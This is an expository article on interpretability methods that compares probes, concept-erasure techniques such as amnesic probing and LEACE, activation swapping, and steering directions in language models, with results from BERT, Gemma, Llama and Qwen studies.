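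A researcher could instead label each input with the network's output. In this response setting, the input is always a common cause of the activation and the output, so a correlation between them doesn't show that the activation affects the output. An activation that tracks sentiment will correlate with a star rating even if the sentiment information reached the rating by another path. Kriegeskorte and Douglas raise the same problem for the brain, where the region under study may not lie on every path from input to behaviour. A transformer, the standard design for language models, has many parallel paths because later tokens can draw on the vectors of any earlier token.

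Showing that a concept affects both an activation and the output does not show that it affects the output through the activation, because it could influence the two separately. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (Weichwald and Peters, 2020) gives an example in which better control of the input doesn't help either. Suppose that drinking alcohol slows activity in several brain regions, and that two of them stay correlated whatever else the researcher takes into account. Either region might influence the other, or a hidden variable might influence both. Experiments that vary only the alcohol would give the same results in every case, so the researcher has to intervene on the regions themselves to distinguish them. In a network, we know from the order of the layers which way any influence must run, but not whether there is any.

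*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) tested the language model Qwen2.5-7B on prompts that asked for the capital of the country in which a given city lies, so the model needed the country but never wrote it. At the last token, the country was readable with 92–100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards, but replacing the whole activation there with the one from a prompt about a different city didn't change the answer. At an earlier position, replacing only the directions that carried the country switched the answer in most pairs of prompts, 79 percentage points more often than replacing random directions did. The model therefore used the country at the earlier position, but not at the last token, where a researcher would most naturally have put the probe.

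*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) reports that, in two families of language models, the circuits that produced the representation a probe reads did not overlap causally with the circuits that generated the output.

### Ordinary text and minimal pairs

When the inputs are ordinary text, it is uncertain whether a concept affects the activations it predicts, because nobody has randomised the concepts. If positive restaurant reviews tend to be longer than negative ones, an encoding probe for sentiment will show a difference even in a unit that responds only to length. Changing a review's sentiment without changing its length would not affect that unit.

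Adding length to the regression fixes this case, but only because we thought of length. Shen and colleagues accept that their encoding probe "remains observational and not interventional".

A *minimal pair* is two inputs that differ in only one respect, so any difference between their activations must come from that change. Merin took 77 arithmetic questions and made ten versions of each chosen number, differing only in the last digit. To remove what the versions have in common, Merin subtracted their average activation from each activation at the prompt's last token, then trained a probe to predict the digit from the remainder. The probe's average accuracy was between 79% and 88% in three language models and higher in a fourth, compared with 10% for guessing. An ordinary probe, which uses one prompt at a time, reached 12–27%, and no more than 52% even after training on about 45,000 questions.

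So a decoding probe can fail badly on information that is demonstrably in the activation. In the minimal pairs, every token that Merin varied also affected the activation at the end of the prompt, including a number in an irrelevant sentence and the name of a colour. If nearly everything in the input has some effect on the activation, then establishing the first arrow, that a particular concept affects the activation, is little evidence that the network needs that concept.

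Digits are also an easy case, because changing one means replacing a single token. Changing a review's opinion of the service means rewriting phrases, and the new wording may differ in other ways. *CausaLM* (2020) judged that training a model to generate texts that differ in only one concept is intractable in most cases. *CEBaB* (2022) relied on people to write the altered versions, and *Faithful Explanations of Black-box NLP Models Using LLM-generated Counterfactuals* (2023) had language models produce approximate ones. Both compare a model's predictions for the original and altered texts, which measures the concept's total effect on the output but doesn't identify the activation that carries it.

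### What a good encoding fit leaves open

Kriegeskorte and Douglas warn against reading too much into an encoding model that predicts well. One mistake, which they call the *feature fallacy*, is to conclude that the activity encodes the particular features in the model. Suppose an encoding probe predicts a unit from a review's scores for food (f) and service (g). The same prediction can be written in terms of their sum and difference:

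w₁f + w₂g = ½(w₁ + w₂)(f + g) + ½(w₁ − w₂)(f − g)

A probe given "overall quality" and "food compared with service" would explain exactly as much variance as one given food and service separately. Randomising food and service separately could show that both affect the unit, but not which pair of quantities the network computes with. Ridge regression can favour one set of features over another, but infinitely many equivalent sets remain.

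Another mistake, the *single-model-significance fallacy*, is to treat a significant fit as evidence for the model. Even a bad model can explain some variance, especially if it has many parameters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas recommend comparing several models by how much of the explainable variance each captures. They also point out that the weights of an encoding model are as hard to interpret as those of a decoder, since a feature unrelated to a unit can get a large weight by correcting for the other features.

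The case for encoding models as theories of the brain applies to models that start from the raw stimulus, such as an image. For a language model, the raw stimulus is the input tokens. A probe that predicts activations from a sentiment label runs in the causal direction, but it leaves out how the model gets from the words to the sentiment.

### Do the rules hold for artificial networks?

Weichwald and colleagues defend the faithfulness assumption by arguing that violations are coincidences. Among the distributions a given graph can produce, the unfaithful ones have measure zero, so they are unlikely unless natural processes tend to produce them. This argument is much weaker for a network, where violations follow from the design.

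The first problem is that activations are deterministic. *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts* (2023) gives the example of a chain A → B → C in which B is an exact function of A. Anyone who knows A already knows B, so B is independent of C given A, even though B causes C. If A is one layer of a network, B the next layer and C the output, an ideal decoder that has A gains nothing from B, so B counts as irrelevant even if all the information passes through it.

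Redundancy causes a similar problem. If two units both equal s, each is relevant for encoding, but neither is relevant for decoding because the other carries the same information. The combined rule then implies that the concept affects each unit only through other measured variables, which is impossible if these two units are the only ones. *Causal discovery on vector-valued variables and consistency-guided aggregation* (2025) states that near-deterministic relationships should be expected wherever a vector's components are almost indistinguishable, and a layer with thousands of correlated units may come close to this.

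The combined rule can't be used to identify indirect effects within a single layer, because there are none. The network computes all the units of an activation in parallel from earlier vectors, so they can't affect one another. A unit that is relevant only for encoding is redundant, not an indirect effect.

The rule that an irrelevant variable can't cause the response also fails for "exclusive or" connections, which *A Weaker Faithfulness Assumption based on Triple Interactions* (2020) lists among the known violations. Suppose a network answers "yes" when exactly one of two units is on, and each unit is on half the time, independently of the other. Neither unit alone is correlated with the answer, but switching either one always reverses it.

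The rule for relevant variables in an encoding probe with randomised inputs still holds, because its derivation doesn't assume faithfulness. But the rule covers only the effect of concepts on activations. To study the effect of activations on outputs, neuroscientists often have to rely on indirect inference, because brain stimulation is usually too broad to count as an intervention on one chosen variable, as Weichwald and Peters explain. Researchers who study artificial networks don't have this limitation.

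## Removing a concept to see whether the output changes

The most direct test of whether a network uses a concept is to delete the concept from its activations, run the later layers and see whether the output changes. This is worth the extra work because networks can carry a lot of decodable information that their task doesn't require.

### Readable properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks on a task for which a chosen property was useless, then probed for that property. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 of 392,702 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Because tense never varied, representing it couldn't help these networks distinguish the three answers. They trained comparison networks on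 the same number of pairs with mixed tenses. They repeated the experiment for whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

These are the probe accuracies for a network that averages its vectors over the sentence, where guessing would get 50%:

| Property | Property varied in training (%) | Property constant in training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 |
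| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 |

In the three other networks tested, the two figures differed by at most three points. The probes couldn't have succeeded by memorising words, because the words that revealed the property in the test sentences didn't appear in the probes' training sentences.

Much of the information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the networks started from random vectors, accuracy on tense fell to about 63%, again whether or not tense had varied. Errors in the filtering could explain some of the remaining accuracy, since the researchers' automatic tense labels agreed with the probing benchmark's labels on only 89% of sentences. A synthetic test avoids this problem. The networks had to determine whether two strings of a's and b's began with the same letter. The researchers inserted a "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe still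 identified which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Smaller networks retained less of this useless information.

Making a concept harder to read also doesn't reliably make a network depend on it less. Sevetlidis (2026), in *A Fiber Criterion for Representation Identifiability in Supervised Learning*, trained image classifiers to distinguish waterbirds from landbirds in photographs whose background, water or land, usually matches the bird. A classifier that relies on the background will do badly on the unusual combinations, such as a waterbird on land. *Worst-group accuracy* is its accuracy on whichever combination of bird and background it handles worst. Sevetlidis compared five training methods, with ten runs each:

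| Training method | Background decodable (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%, ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 88.7 | 59.0 ± 11.7 |
| Bottleneck | 82.1 | 55.2 ± 8.4 |
| Variational bottleneck | 85.5 | 54.5 ± 7.8 |
| Penalty for reacting to image transformations | 89.3 | 63.1 ± 11.9 |
| Contrastive | 89.3 | 60.0 ± 7.6 |

The two bottleneck methods, which compress the activations, made the background harder to decode, but their average worst-group accuracy was lower than that of standard training. The runs vary too much to rank the methods. The background stayed at least 82% decodable throughout, so the results are evidence only that a modest reduction in decodability brought no visible benefit.

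During training, a model can also come to depend less on a concept that stays easy to decode. In the Pythia models that Wang and colleagues studied, the sensitivity of the loss to a part-of-speech probe's directions peaked within about the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and then declined, but part of speech remained easy to decode.

### Removing a concept by repeated projection

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed removing a concept and measuring the effect on the network's task. Their procedure has five steps:

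1. Fit a linear probe for the concept to the activations at one layer.
2. Project out the probe's direction. If its weight vector is w, each activation X becomes X′ = X − (w·X / w·w) w. The probe's weighted sum is now zero for every input.
3. Fit a new probe to the altered activations. If it still beats guessing the most common label, project out its direction as well. Repeat until a new probe comes within one percentage point of guessing.
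4. Feed the altered activations into the rest of the network and record the output.
5. Start again from the original activations, remove the same number of random directions, and compare.

Steps 1 to 3 are an existing method called *iterative nullspace projection*. A probe for a concept with several labels has a weight vector for each label, so every round removes several directions. The last step is needed because deleting any part of an activation can harm the network. Only damage beyond that caused by removing random directions counts as evidence that the network uses the concept.

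Repetition is necessary because projecting out a filter usually leaves some of the concept behind. Take the two units x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d again, where s is the concept and d is an unrelated signal. The best filter is [1, −1], and its output is s. Projecting it out gives

X′ = [s + d, d] − (s/2) [1, −1] = [s/2 + d, s/2 + d]

Both units now equal half of s + 2d. If s has variance 1 and d has variance 4, the correlation of s + 2d with s is

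1 / √(1 + 4 × 4) ≈ 0.24

A second probe would detect this, and projecting out its direction, [1, 1], would leave nothing. The procedure would have removed the concept only by also deleting d.

Projecting out the pattern, [1, 0], leaves [0, d], which does not contain s. Projecting out the pattern removes linear information in general, because the pattern a is proportional to the covariance between the activation and the concept. Removing a therefore reduces that covariance to zero in one step.

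### What removal did to BERT's predictions

Elazar and colleagues applied the procedure to BERT's last layer, just before it predicts a word. They first left the word visible in the text, a setting in which BERT gets about 94% of words right.

| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Directions removed | Word accuracy after removal (%) | Word accuracy after random removal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
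| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

The result for 12-tag part of speech is good evidence that BERT uses the concept. Removing it lowered accuracy by 32 points, compared with 4 or 5 for random directions. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's own training, removing part of speech lowered accuracy from 57% to 33%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 55%. Most of the loss was on function words. Accuracy on hidden conjunctions dropped from 78% to 4%, compared with a drop from 43% to 34% on nouns. BERT now predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a".

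By contrast, removing phrase boundaries did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words when the word was visible, even though probes found the boundaries with 83–85% accuracy, compared with 59% for guessing. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT no longer uses this information by the last layer. In support of this, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce BERT's accuracy on hidden words, though not by much for the start of a phrase.

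The evidence on grammatical relations is much weaker. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions lowered accuracy nearly as much. When the words were hidden, the procedure removed every direction, so accuracy was 4.67% for both targeted and random removal.

Elazar and colleagues also report that a property's probe accuracy barely correlated with the effect of removing it (a rank correlation of about 0.09 in size, p = 0.87). This result is less informative than it looks because it covers only six properties, and raw accuracy overstates how well the named-entity probe does, since always guessing "not a name" is 86% accurate. Using each probe's gain over guessing instead gives a rank correlation of about 0.77 with the loss of word accuracy. The ranking by loss also exactly matches the ranking by number of directions removed,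 which makes the losses hard to compare, as Elazar and colleagues acknowledge. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence that a readable property can go unused at a given layer.

### Removing a concept with one formula

Deleting hundreds of directions to remove one property is a blunt test. *LEACE* (2023) replaces the repeated projections with a formula that removes all linear information about a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. With μ for the average activation and Σ for the covariance matrix of the activations, the edited activation is

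X′ = X − Σ^(1/2) P Σ^(−1/2) (X − μ)

Read from right to left, the formula subtracts the average, rescales the activation so that its units are uncorrelated and have equal variances, uses the projection P to isolate the part that varies with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. It then subtracts the result from X. In the rescaled activation, a filter and its pattern point in the same direction, so there is no need to choose between them. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that a yes-or-no concept takes up at most one such direction. A concept with 12 labels takes up at most 11, whereas the iterative method removed 264 directions for BERT's 12 part-of-speech tags.

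For a single yes-or-no concept, the formula reduces to

X′ = X − a · (w·(X − μ)) / (w·a)

where a is the pattern and w is the filter of a least-squares probe. The filter measures how much of the concept is present, and the formula then subtracts that amount along the pattern. In the two-unit example, this removes s from x₁ and leaves everything else alone:

| Method | Edited activation | Correlation with s | Average squared change |
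|---|---|---|---|
| Project out the filter | [s/2 + d, s/2 + d] | 0.24 | 0.5 |
| Project out the pattern | [0, d] | 0 | 5 |
| LEACE | [d, d] | 0 | 1 |

Projecting out the pattern removes the concept, but it also removes d from the first unit. LEACE makes the smallest change to the activations that leaves them uncorrelated with the concept.

If the labels are available while the network runs, an even more precise edit is possible. It subtracts what a linear encoding probe predicts from the label:

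X′ = X − Cov(X, Y) Var(Y)⁻¹ (Y − mean of Y)

The edited activation then equals the encoding probe's error plus the average activation. The edit therefore leaves only the share of variance that the probe doesn't explain.

After any of these exact edits, the activations have *linear guardedness*, which means that no linear probe can achieve a lower average loss than one that ignores the activation. This holds for the usual convex losses, such as the one for logistic regression, but *Erasing the Wrong Thing* points out that a linear score can still rank examples better than chance. Suppose the activation's value along some direction is 0 for every input without the concept, and is +1 for 90% of inputs with the concept and −9 for the rest. Both averages are zero, so LEACE doesn't change this direction and logistic regression learns nothing from it, but an input with the concept still scores higher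 than one without it 90% of the time.

*Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes another approach, RLACE, which trains a linear predictor to recover the concept while training a projection of limited size to prevent this.

### Why a change in output can mislead

A test of whether a model uses a concept should change that concept and nothing else. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) sets the same condition for showing direct causation. Removing a concept often fails to meet this condition.

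Removing a concept also removes anything correlated with it. Suppose a layer represents only the length of a restaurant review, and positive reviews tend to be longer. Every unit that tracks length is then correlated with sentiment, so removing sentiment also removes length. If the network relies on length, its output will change, and a researcher could conclude that the network uses sentiment, which the layer doesn't represent. Removing random directions as a control wouldn't reveal this error, because random directions mostly miss length.

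As a second control for this problem, Elazar and colleagues gave the correct labels back to the altered network as extra inputs and retrained its output step. For 12-tag part of speech with visible words, accuracy rose from 62% to 97%, so restoring the tags was enough to make up for the damage. For grammatical relations, it rose only to 74%, below the original 94%, which suggests that the removal had taken other information too. Full recovery doesn't prove that the removal was precise, because the retrained step may use the labels to make up for other losses. The removal method SPLINCE instead preserves the covariance between the activations and the label of the network's main task.

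The output can also change because the edited activation is one the network never produces. If a unit is normally between 40 and 60, a projection that sets it to zero may disrupt later layers whatever the unit represents. LEACE avoids this shift by preserving the unit's average. But if a unit is always +1 or −1, its average can be 0, which the later layers have never received either.

### Why an unchanged output can mislead

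If the output doesn't change, the concept may have survived in a nonlinear form. Suppose a unit is +1 for positive reviews of Italian restaurants and negative reviews of sushi restaurants, and −1 for the other two kinds. With equal numbers of each kind, the unit's average is the same for positive and negative reviews, so a linear removal method doesn't change it. A later layer with access to the cuisine can still recover the sentiment by reversing the unit's sign for sushi reviews. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* therefore distinguishes linear guardedness over all inputs from a stricter condition that must hold separately within each class of the network's task.

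Later layers can also restore what a researcher removes. Elazar and colleagues removed part of speech from one BERT layer at a time, with the words visible, and fitted new probes to the layers after it. When they removed it from any of the first seven layers, the later probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than usual. Removing it from the upper layers lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points. An unchanged output after an early removal might therefore only mean that later layers rebuilt the information.

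### Swapping activations

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by changing the concept's value instead of deleting it. They run the network on two inputs, A and B, that differ in the concept. Then they run A again, but insert B's activation at one layer and position. If the network uses the concept there, the output for A should move towards the output for B. This prediction is more specific than predicting that removal will do some damage. The inserted activation also comes from a real run of the network, although it may not fit with the rest of A's run.

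An activation contains more than the concept, so A and B should otherwise be as similar as possible. Alternatively, the researcher can swap only the concept's directions:

X′ = X_A + P (X_B − X_A)

where P now projects onto those directions. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, swapped whole activations and used a control for the rest of their content. They gave the language model Gemma 3 27B a trivia question and its own earlier answer, then asked it to rate its confidence in words. They wanted to know whether the model forms a judgement of its confidence right after the answer or only when it has to report one.

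The activation at the line break after the answer in one trial was inserted at the same position in another, leaving the second trial's question and answer unchanged. An activation from a low-confidence trial lowered the confidence the model reported in a high-confidence trial, and the reverse swap raised it. Control swaps between two trials with the same level of confidence also brought in content from an unrelated question, but they had smaller effects. The difference in effect between the two kinds of swap peaked at layer 26.

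Probes could also decode confidence from the token right after the line break, but swapping or averaging the activations there had no visible effect. Interventions just before the answer had no effect either, although a linear probe there explained about 20% of the variation in reported confidence, compared with about 75% at the line break.

The study also shows that a removal test can easily miss a position's role. When the researchers replaced the activation at the line break with an average over high- and low-confidence trials, they only partly disrupted the confidence report. In Magistral Small, a model that writes out its reasoning, swapping activations showed that the line break played a role, but replacing them with the average did not. Kumaran and colleagues attribute this to other copies of the information in the reasoning text. Similarly, preventing the final position in Gemma from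 drawing directly on the line break made no difference when over a hundred tokens separated the two. With a much shorter prompt, it changed the reported confidence in up to 21% of trials, compared with about 10% for a control position.

They also checked whether their edits had produced unnatural activations. The edits changed activations by no more than they normally differ between trials, and edits of about the same size at the control position had no effect. This makes general disruption an unlikely explanation. But the swaps transferred everything that tends to accompany high confidence, so they don't establish which of these affected the report.

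### From a probe to an intervention on confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) tests whether a model uses its confidence to decide what to do. The researchers gave language models multiple-choice questions with four answers and recorded each model's confidence in two ways, from the probability it assigned to its choice and from a separate verbal rating. They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain.

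Higher confidence in the first round predicted less abstention in the second. For GPT-4o, an extra 10 percentage points of confidence was associated with a drop of about 12 percentage points in the chance of abstaining. Confidence had roughly ten times the effect of the question's difficulty or topic. In Gemma 3 27B, whose activations the researchers could inspect, linear probes just before the answer explained up to 58% of the variance in probability-based confidence and 39% in verbal confidence.

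These results are only correlations, so they intervened on Gemma by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations. The direction was the mean difference in activations between 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence trials. They added or subtracted multiples of it on 500 new questions. Without steering, the model abstained on 28% of questions. Steering strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7%.

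This is strong evidence that the model's decision depends on something along this direction, but it's less clear that it depends on confidence specifically. The researchers selected trials by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability of abstaining. The low-confidence trials were therefore partly ones in which the model was already inclined to abstain, and the direction may represent that inclination. They ruled out some other explanations by using only trials with correct answers and balancing which answer the model had chosen.

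They also estimated that 67% of the steering effect passed through a shift in confidence, and 26% through a change in how the model turns confidence into a decision. However, they measured the shift in confidence as the change in the best answer's probability minus the change in the probability of abstaining. A model that picks the most probable option abstains whenever abstaining is more probable than the best answer, so this measure is almost certain to account for much of the effect.

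A follow-up study of Gemma 4 31B, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), supports the narrower reading. It took the directions for verbal confidence and probability-based confidence, removed from each the part it shared with the other, and steered with what remained. The part specific to verbal confidence still affected whether the model answered or abstained, mainly by increasing abstention when steered towards low confidence. The paper concludes that a model's reported confidence has more to do with its readiness to commit to an answer than with whether the answer is correct.

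Even if a model's activations encode whether a question is answerable, that information may not control whether the model abstains. *Abstention geometry knowledge and behaviour are dissociable* reports that a linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B identified unanswerable questions with 97.4% balanced accuracy, but the model abstained on only 24.4% of them.

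## Whether the direction that reads a concept also changes it

Researchers steered Gemma's confidence by adding the mean difference to its activations. Someone who has already fitted a decoding probe could add the probe's weight vector instead, and Sadeghi and Becker observe that steering methods often reuse probe directions this way. But in most comparisons so far, the direction that reads a concept best has steered less well than the mean difference or a direction close to it.

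### Comparing directions at equal side effects

Take the two units x₁ = s + d and x₂ = d again, and suppose that later layers compute two outputs, x₁ − x₂ and x₂. The first equals the concept s and the second equals the unrelated signal d. A researcher who wants to change the first output adds a vector of length 1, either along the filter, [1, −1], or along the pattern, [1, 0]:

| Push of length 1 | Change in x₁ − x₂ | Change in x₂ |
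|---|---|---|
| Along the filter | 1.41 | −0.71 |
| Along the pattern | 1 | 0 |

A push along the filter moves the target further, but it also disturbs an output unrelated to the concept. If the researcher accepts a disturbance of at most 0.1, a push along the filter can be only 0.14 long, which moves the target by 0.2. A push along the pattern never disturbs that output, so it can be any length. A fair comparison therefore uses pushes with the same side effect, even if their lengths differ.

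The pattern doesn't have to win such a comparison. Let g be the gradient of the target output, which lists how much it changes with each unit. For a small push of length a along a unit vector w,

change in target ≈ a (g·w)

side effect ≈ ½ a² wᵀFw

where the matrix F describes how sensitive the model's other predictions are to pushes in each direction. If F has an inverse, the best direction for a given side effect is proportional to F⁻¹g. Both g and F depend on the layers after the activation, whereas the filter and the pattern depend only on activations and labels. So nothing in the definitions of the filter and the pattern settles which one steers better, and researchers have to try them.

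### From the probe to the mean difference

Sadeghi and Becker tried a whole range of directions in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 3 12B. Besides sentiment, they studied truthfulness, using 817 questions from a benchmark called TruthfulQA that come with lists of true and false answers. Their directions have the form

w_λ ∝ (S + λI)⁻¹ Δμ

where Δμ is the mean difference, S is the covariance of the activations within each class, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is large, S hardly matters and w_λ is the mean difference. As λ shrinks, w_λ turns away from directions in which activations of the same class vary a lot, as a decoding probe's weights do.

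In the two-unit example, let s be either +1 or −1 and let d have variance 4. Every entry of S is then 4, and the formula gives a direction proportional to

[4 + λ, −4]

This direction is the filter, [1, −1], when λ is close to zero, is [1, −0.5] when λ is 4, and approaches the pattern, [1, 0], as λ grows. Sadeghi and Becker express λ in multiples of τ, the average within-class variance of a unit. In this example, τ is 4.

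They measured how well each direction reads the concept by its AUROC on new texts. To measure steering, they added the direction to the activations while the model ran. For truthfulness, they recorded how much this raised the log-probability of the true answer relative to the most likely false one. For sentiment, they gave the model the first 24 words of a review followed by "Overall, the experience was", and recorded the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones.

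The side effect, K, is the average KL divergence between the model's next-token predictions with and without the push, on 200 neutral sentences from Wikipedia. Sadeghi and Becker tried six strengths for each direction and interpolated to find its effect at a fixed K. They chose this value of K separately for each model and concept, between 0.001 and 0.003 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits).

In all six combinations of model and concept, reading was best near λ = τ, where the AUROC was 0.96 to 0.98. At the mean difference, it fell to between 0.60 and 0.89. Steering was best much closer to the mean difference. Each range in the table covers the directions within one standard error of the best, and the last two columns give the effect of the direction at λ = τ as a percentage of the mean difference's effect.

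| Concept | Model | Best λ for reading | Best λ for steering | Effect at τ (%) | Effect at τ, matched texts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama | τ–3τ | 316τ | 21 | 29 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen | τ | 100τ–316τ | 25 | 19 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma | 0.3τ–τ | 32τ | 64 | 130 |
| Sentiment | Llama | 3τ | 32τ | 76 | 22 |
| Sentiment | Qwen | 3τ | 32τ | 79 | 34 |
| Sentiment | Gemma | τ | 10τ–32τ | 100 | 54 |

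For truthfulness, the best probe had 21% to 64% of the mean difference's effect. No direction clearly beat the mean difference. The largest gain over it was 9.6%, in Qwen, just short of the 10% threshold that Sadeghi and Becker had set in advance.

They repeated the measurements at ten layers in each model, with a coarser set of directions. The best steering directions lay closer to the mean difference than the best reading directions in 59 of the 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, although the two ranges overlapped in four of those 59. The exception was truthfulness at an early layer of Llama, where the mean difference didn't steer at all. The separation also held in the four cases where they could reach the same side effect by rotating the activations towards a direction instead of adding it.

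In the most striking results, Gemma's mean-difference directions had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment, but they still steered both. A direction separates two classes poorly if activations within each class vary widely along it, but pushing activations along that direction can still change the output.

A simple model explains much of the pattern in these results. Suppose that the output responds only to the part of a push that lies along the mean difference. The effect of w_λ relative to the mean difference is then

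(length of push allowed for w_λ / length allowed for Δμ) × cosine between w_λ and Δμ

Near the best probe, this cosine was between 0.25 and 0.46, and the budget allowed a push only 1.3 to 1.5 times as long as one along the mean difference. The extra length therefore couldn't make up for the difference in direction. The model correctly predicted where steering would be best in all six cases. It underestimated some effects, particularly in Gemma and for sentiment, so the other parts of the push must sometimes matter too.

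### The sentiment exception

Sentiment looked different at first, because the best sentiment probe steered about as well as the mean difference, with 99% to 111% of its effect. Directions between the two steered better still. Sadeghi and Becker chose the best of these on half of the test reviews, and its effect on the other half was 27% to 56% larger than the mean difference's.

Much of this arose because the probe had read the first 120 words of each review, while the model was steered on a much shorter prompt. Sadeghi and Becker ran a control in which the probe read the steering prompt itself. The advantage of the intermediate directions disappeared in Llama and Gemma and shrank from 56% to 31% in Qwen. The direction at λ = τ now had only 22% to 54% of the mean difference's effect.

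These last figures slightly exaggerate the gap, because with the shorter texts λ = τ was no longer the best probe in every model. In Llama, the best sentiment probe was now at λ = 32τ, much closer to the mean difference. The control also changed the truthfulness results in Gemma, where removing an instruction from the prompt cut the mean difference's effect by about two thirds. The direction at λ = τ then steered 30% better than the mean difference.

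The best steering direction still lay closer to the mean difference than the best probe did in all six matched comparisons. So there is good evidence that the best directions for reading and steering a concept differ, but how much worse a probe steers depends on the concept, the prompt and the model. Sadeghi and Becker also computed their directions from a formula, and a logistic regression trained in the usual way might behave somewhat differently.

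### Moving a direction to another model

Researchers also need to treat reading and steering directions differently when transferring them from one model to another. Sadeghi and Becker used neutral text to fit a linear map, M, that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and another, N, that predicts A's from B's.

A steering direction is a movement. If A's activation moves by v, the predicted activation in B moves by Mv, so that is the direction to add in B. A probe is a scoring rule. To apply A's probe, w, to an activation X_B from model B, one first has to convert the activation into A's terms:

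w·(N X_B) = (Nᵀw)·X_B

so the probe to use in B is Nᵀw.

Transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the second model's own probes. Steering with transferred mean differences had 44% to 93% of the effect of steering with the second model's own mean differences. Transfer reduced steering more than reading in 11 of the 12 combinations of model pair and concept.

That comparison is weaker than it sounds, partly because an AUROC close to 1 changes little even when a probe gets noticeably worse. On a scale without this ceiling, steering lost more in only 9 of the 12 cases. The maps also explained only 13% to 47% of the variance in activations for the concept texts, so errors in the maps may account for part of the loss. Nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the thresholds that Sadeghi and Becker had fixed in advance.

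Transfer between models gives better evidence that the two kinds of direction are different objects. When Gemma's mean difference was transferred to Llama and Qwen as a movement, it steered them 62% to 81% as strongly as their own mean differences did. The same vector had almost no effect when transferred as a probe.

### Five hundred concepts

Sadeghi and Becker tested only a few concepts. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 500 concepts, using two layers in each of two Gemma 2 models. They had a language model write the examples for each concept, such as responses that mention the Golden Gate Bridge, and gave each method 144 training examples.

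For steering, a language model gave each response three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any of them is zero. A push strong enough to garble the text scores badly even if it inserts the concept. The score thus also accounts for side effects, measured in the steered text itself.

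| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by its existing label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |

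The mean difference and the probe were equally good detectors, but the mean difference scored more than twice as high at steering. Similarly, with the sparse autoencoder, choosing the feature that best detected the concept raised detection from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

The mean difference was a much better detector here than in Sadeghi and Becker's study, perhaps because the concepts were easy to spot. A classifier that only counted words reached 0.914. The mean difference's steering score was also low in absolute terms, at about a quarter of the score for asking the model to include the concept.

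A sparse autoencoder has separate directions for reading a concept and changing it, with the encoder acting as a filter and the decoder as a pattern. Wu and colleagues used the encoder to detect concepts and the decoder to steer, so a poor choice between the two doesn't explain the low steering scores. The choice of features may partly explain them. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to concepts using tags that people had given to posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites, and filtered the features by a measure of how strongly each affects the output. The selected features steered almost as well as a standard fine-tuning method, but not as well as prompting. They report that matching features to tags alone also found features with a surprisingly strong causal effect. How well a feature reads a concept can therefore help identify a direction for steering,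 even if the direction that reads best doesn't always steer best.

### A decoding direction that steers well

Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found both a probe direction that barely steers and one that steers well. They gave models conflicting instructions, such as a developer's instruction to answer in JSON (a data format) and a user's request for plain prose. They then read from the activation just before the response which instruction the model would follow. (Like the recovery labels in Mehrafarin and Konstas's study, this label comes from the model's own behaviour.)

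In Llama 3.1 8B, the mean difference predicted the outcome with 81% balanced accuracy at its best layer, barely above the 80% for a classifier given only the type of conflict and the style of the instructions. Logistic regression reached 92%, and the mean difference adjusted for within-class covariance reached 97%. The three directions were only weakly similar, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30.

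Without steering, Llama followed the developer in 13.2% of responses on four of these conflicts. Steering along the covariance-adjusted direction, which separated the two outcomes best, raised this only to 15.6%. Balp-Straffon and colleagues then trained a logistic probe for each conflict, and steering along the average of the four probes raised it to 53.0%. At a somewhat lower strength, steering along the average gave 39.5%, while steering along each probe separately gave only 11% to 26%.

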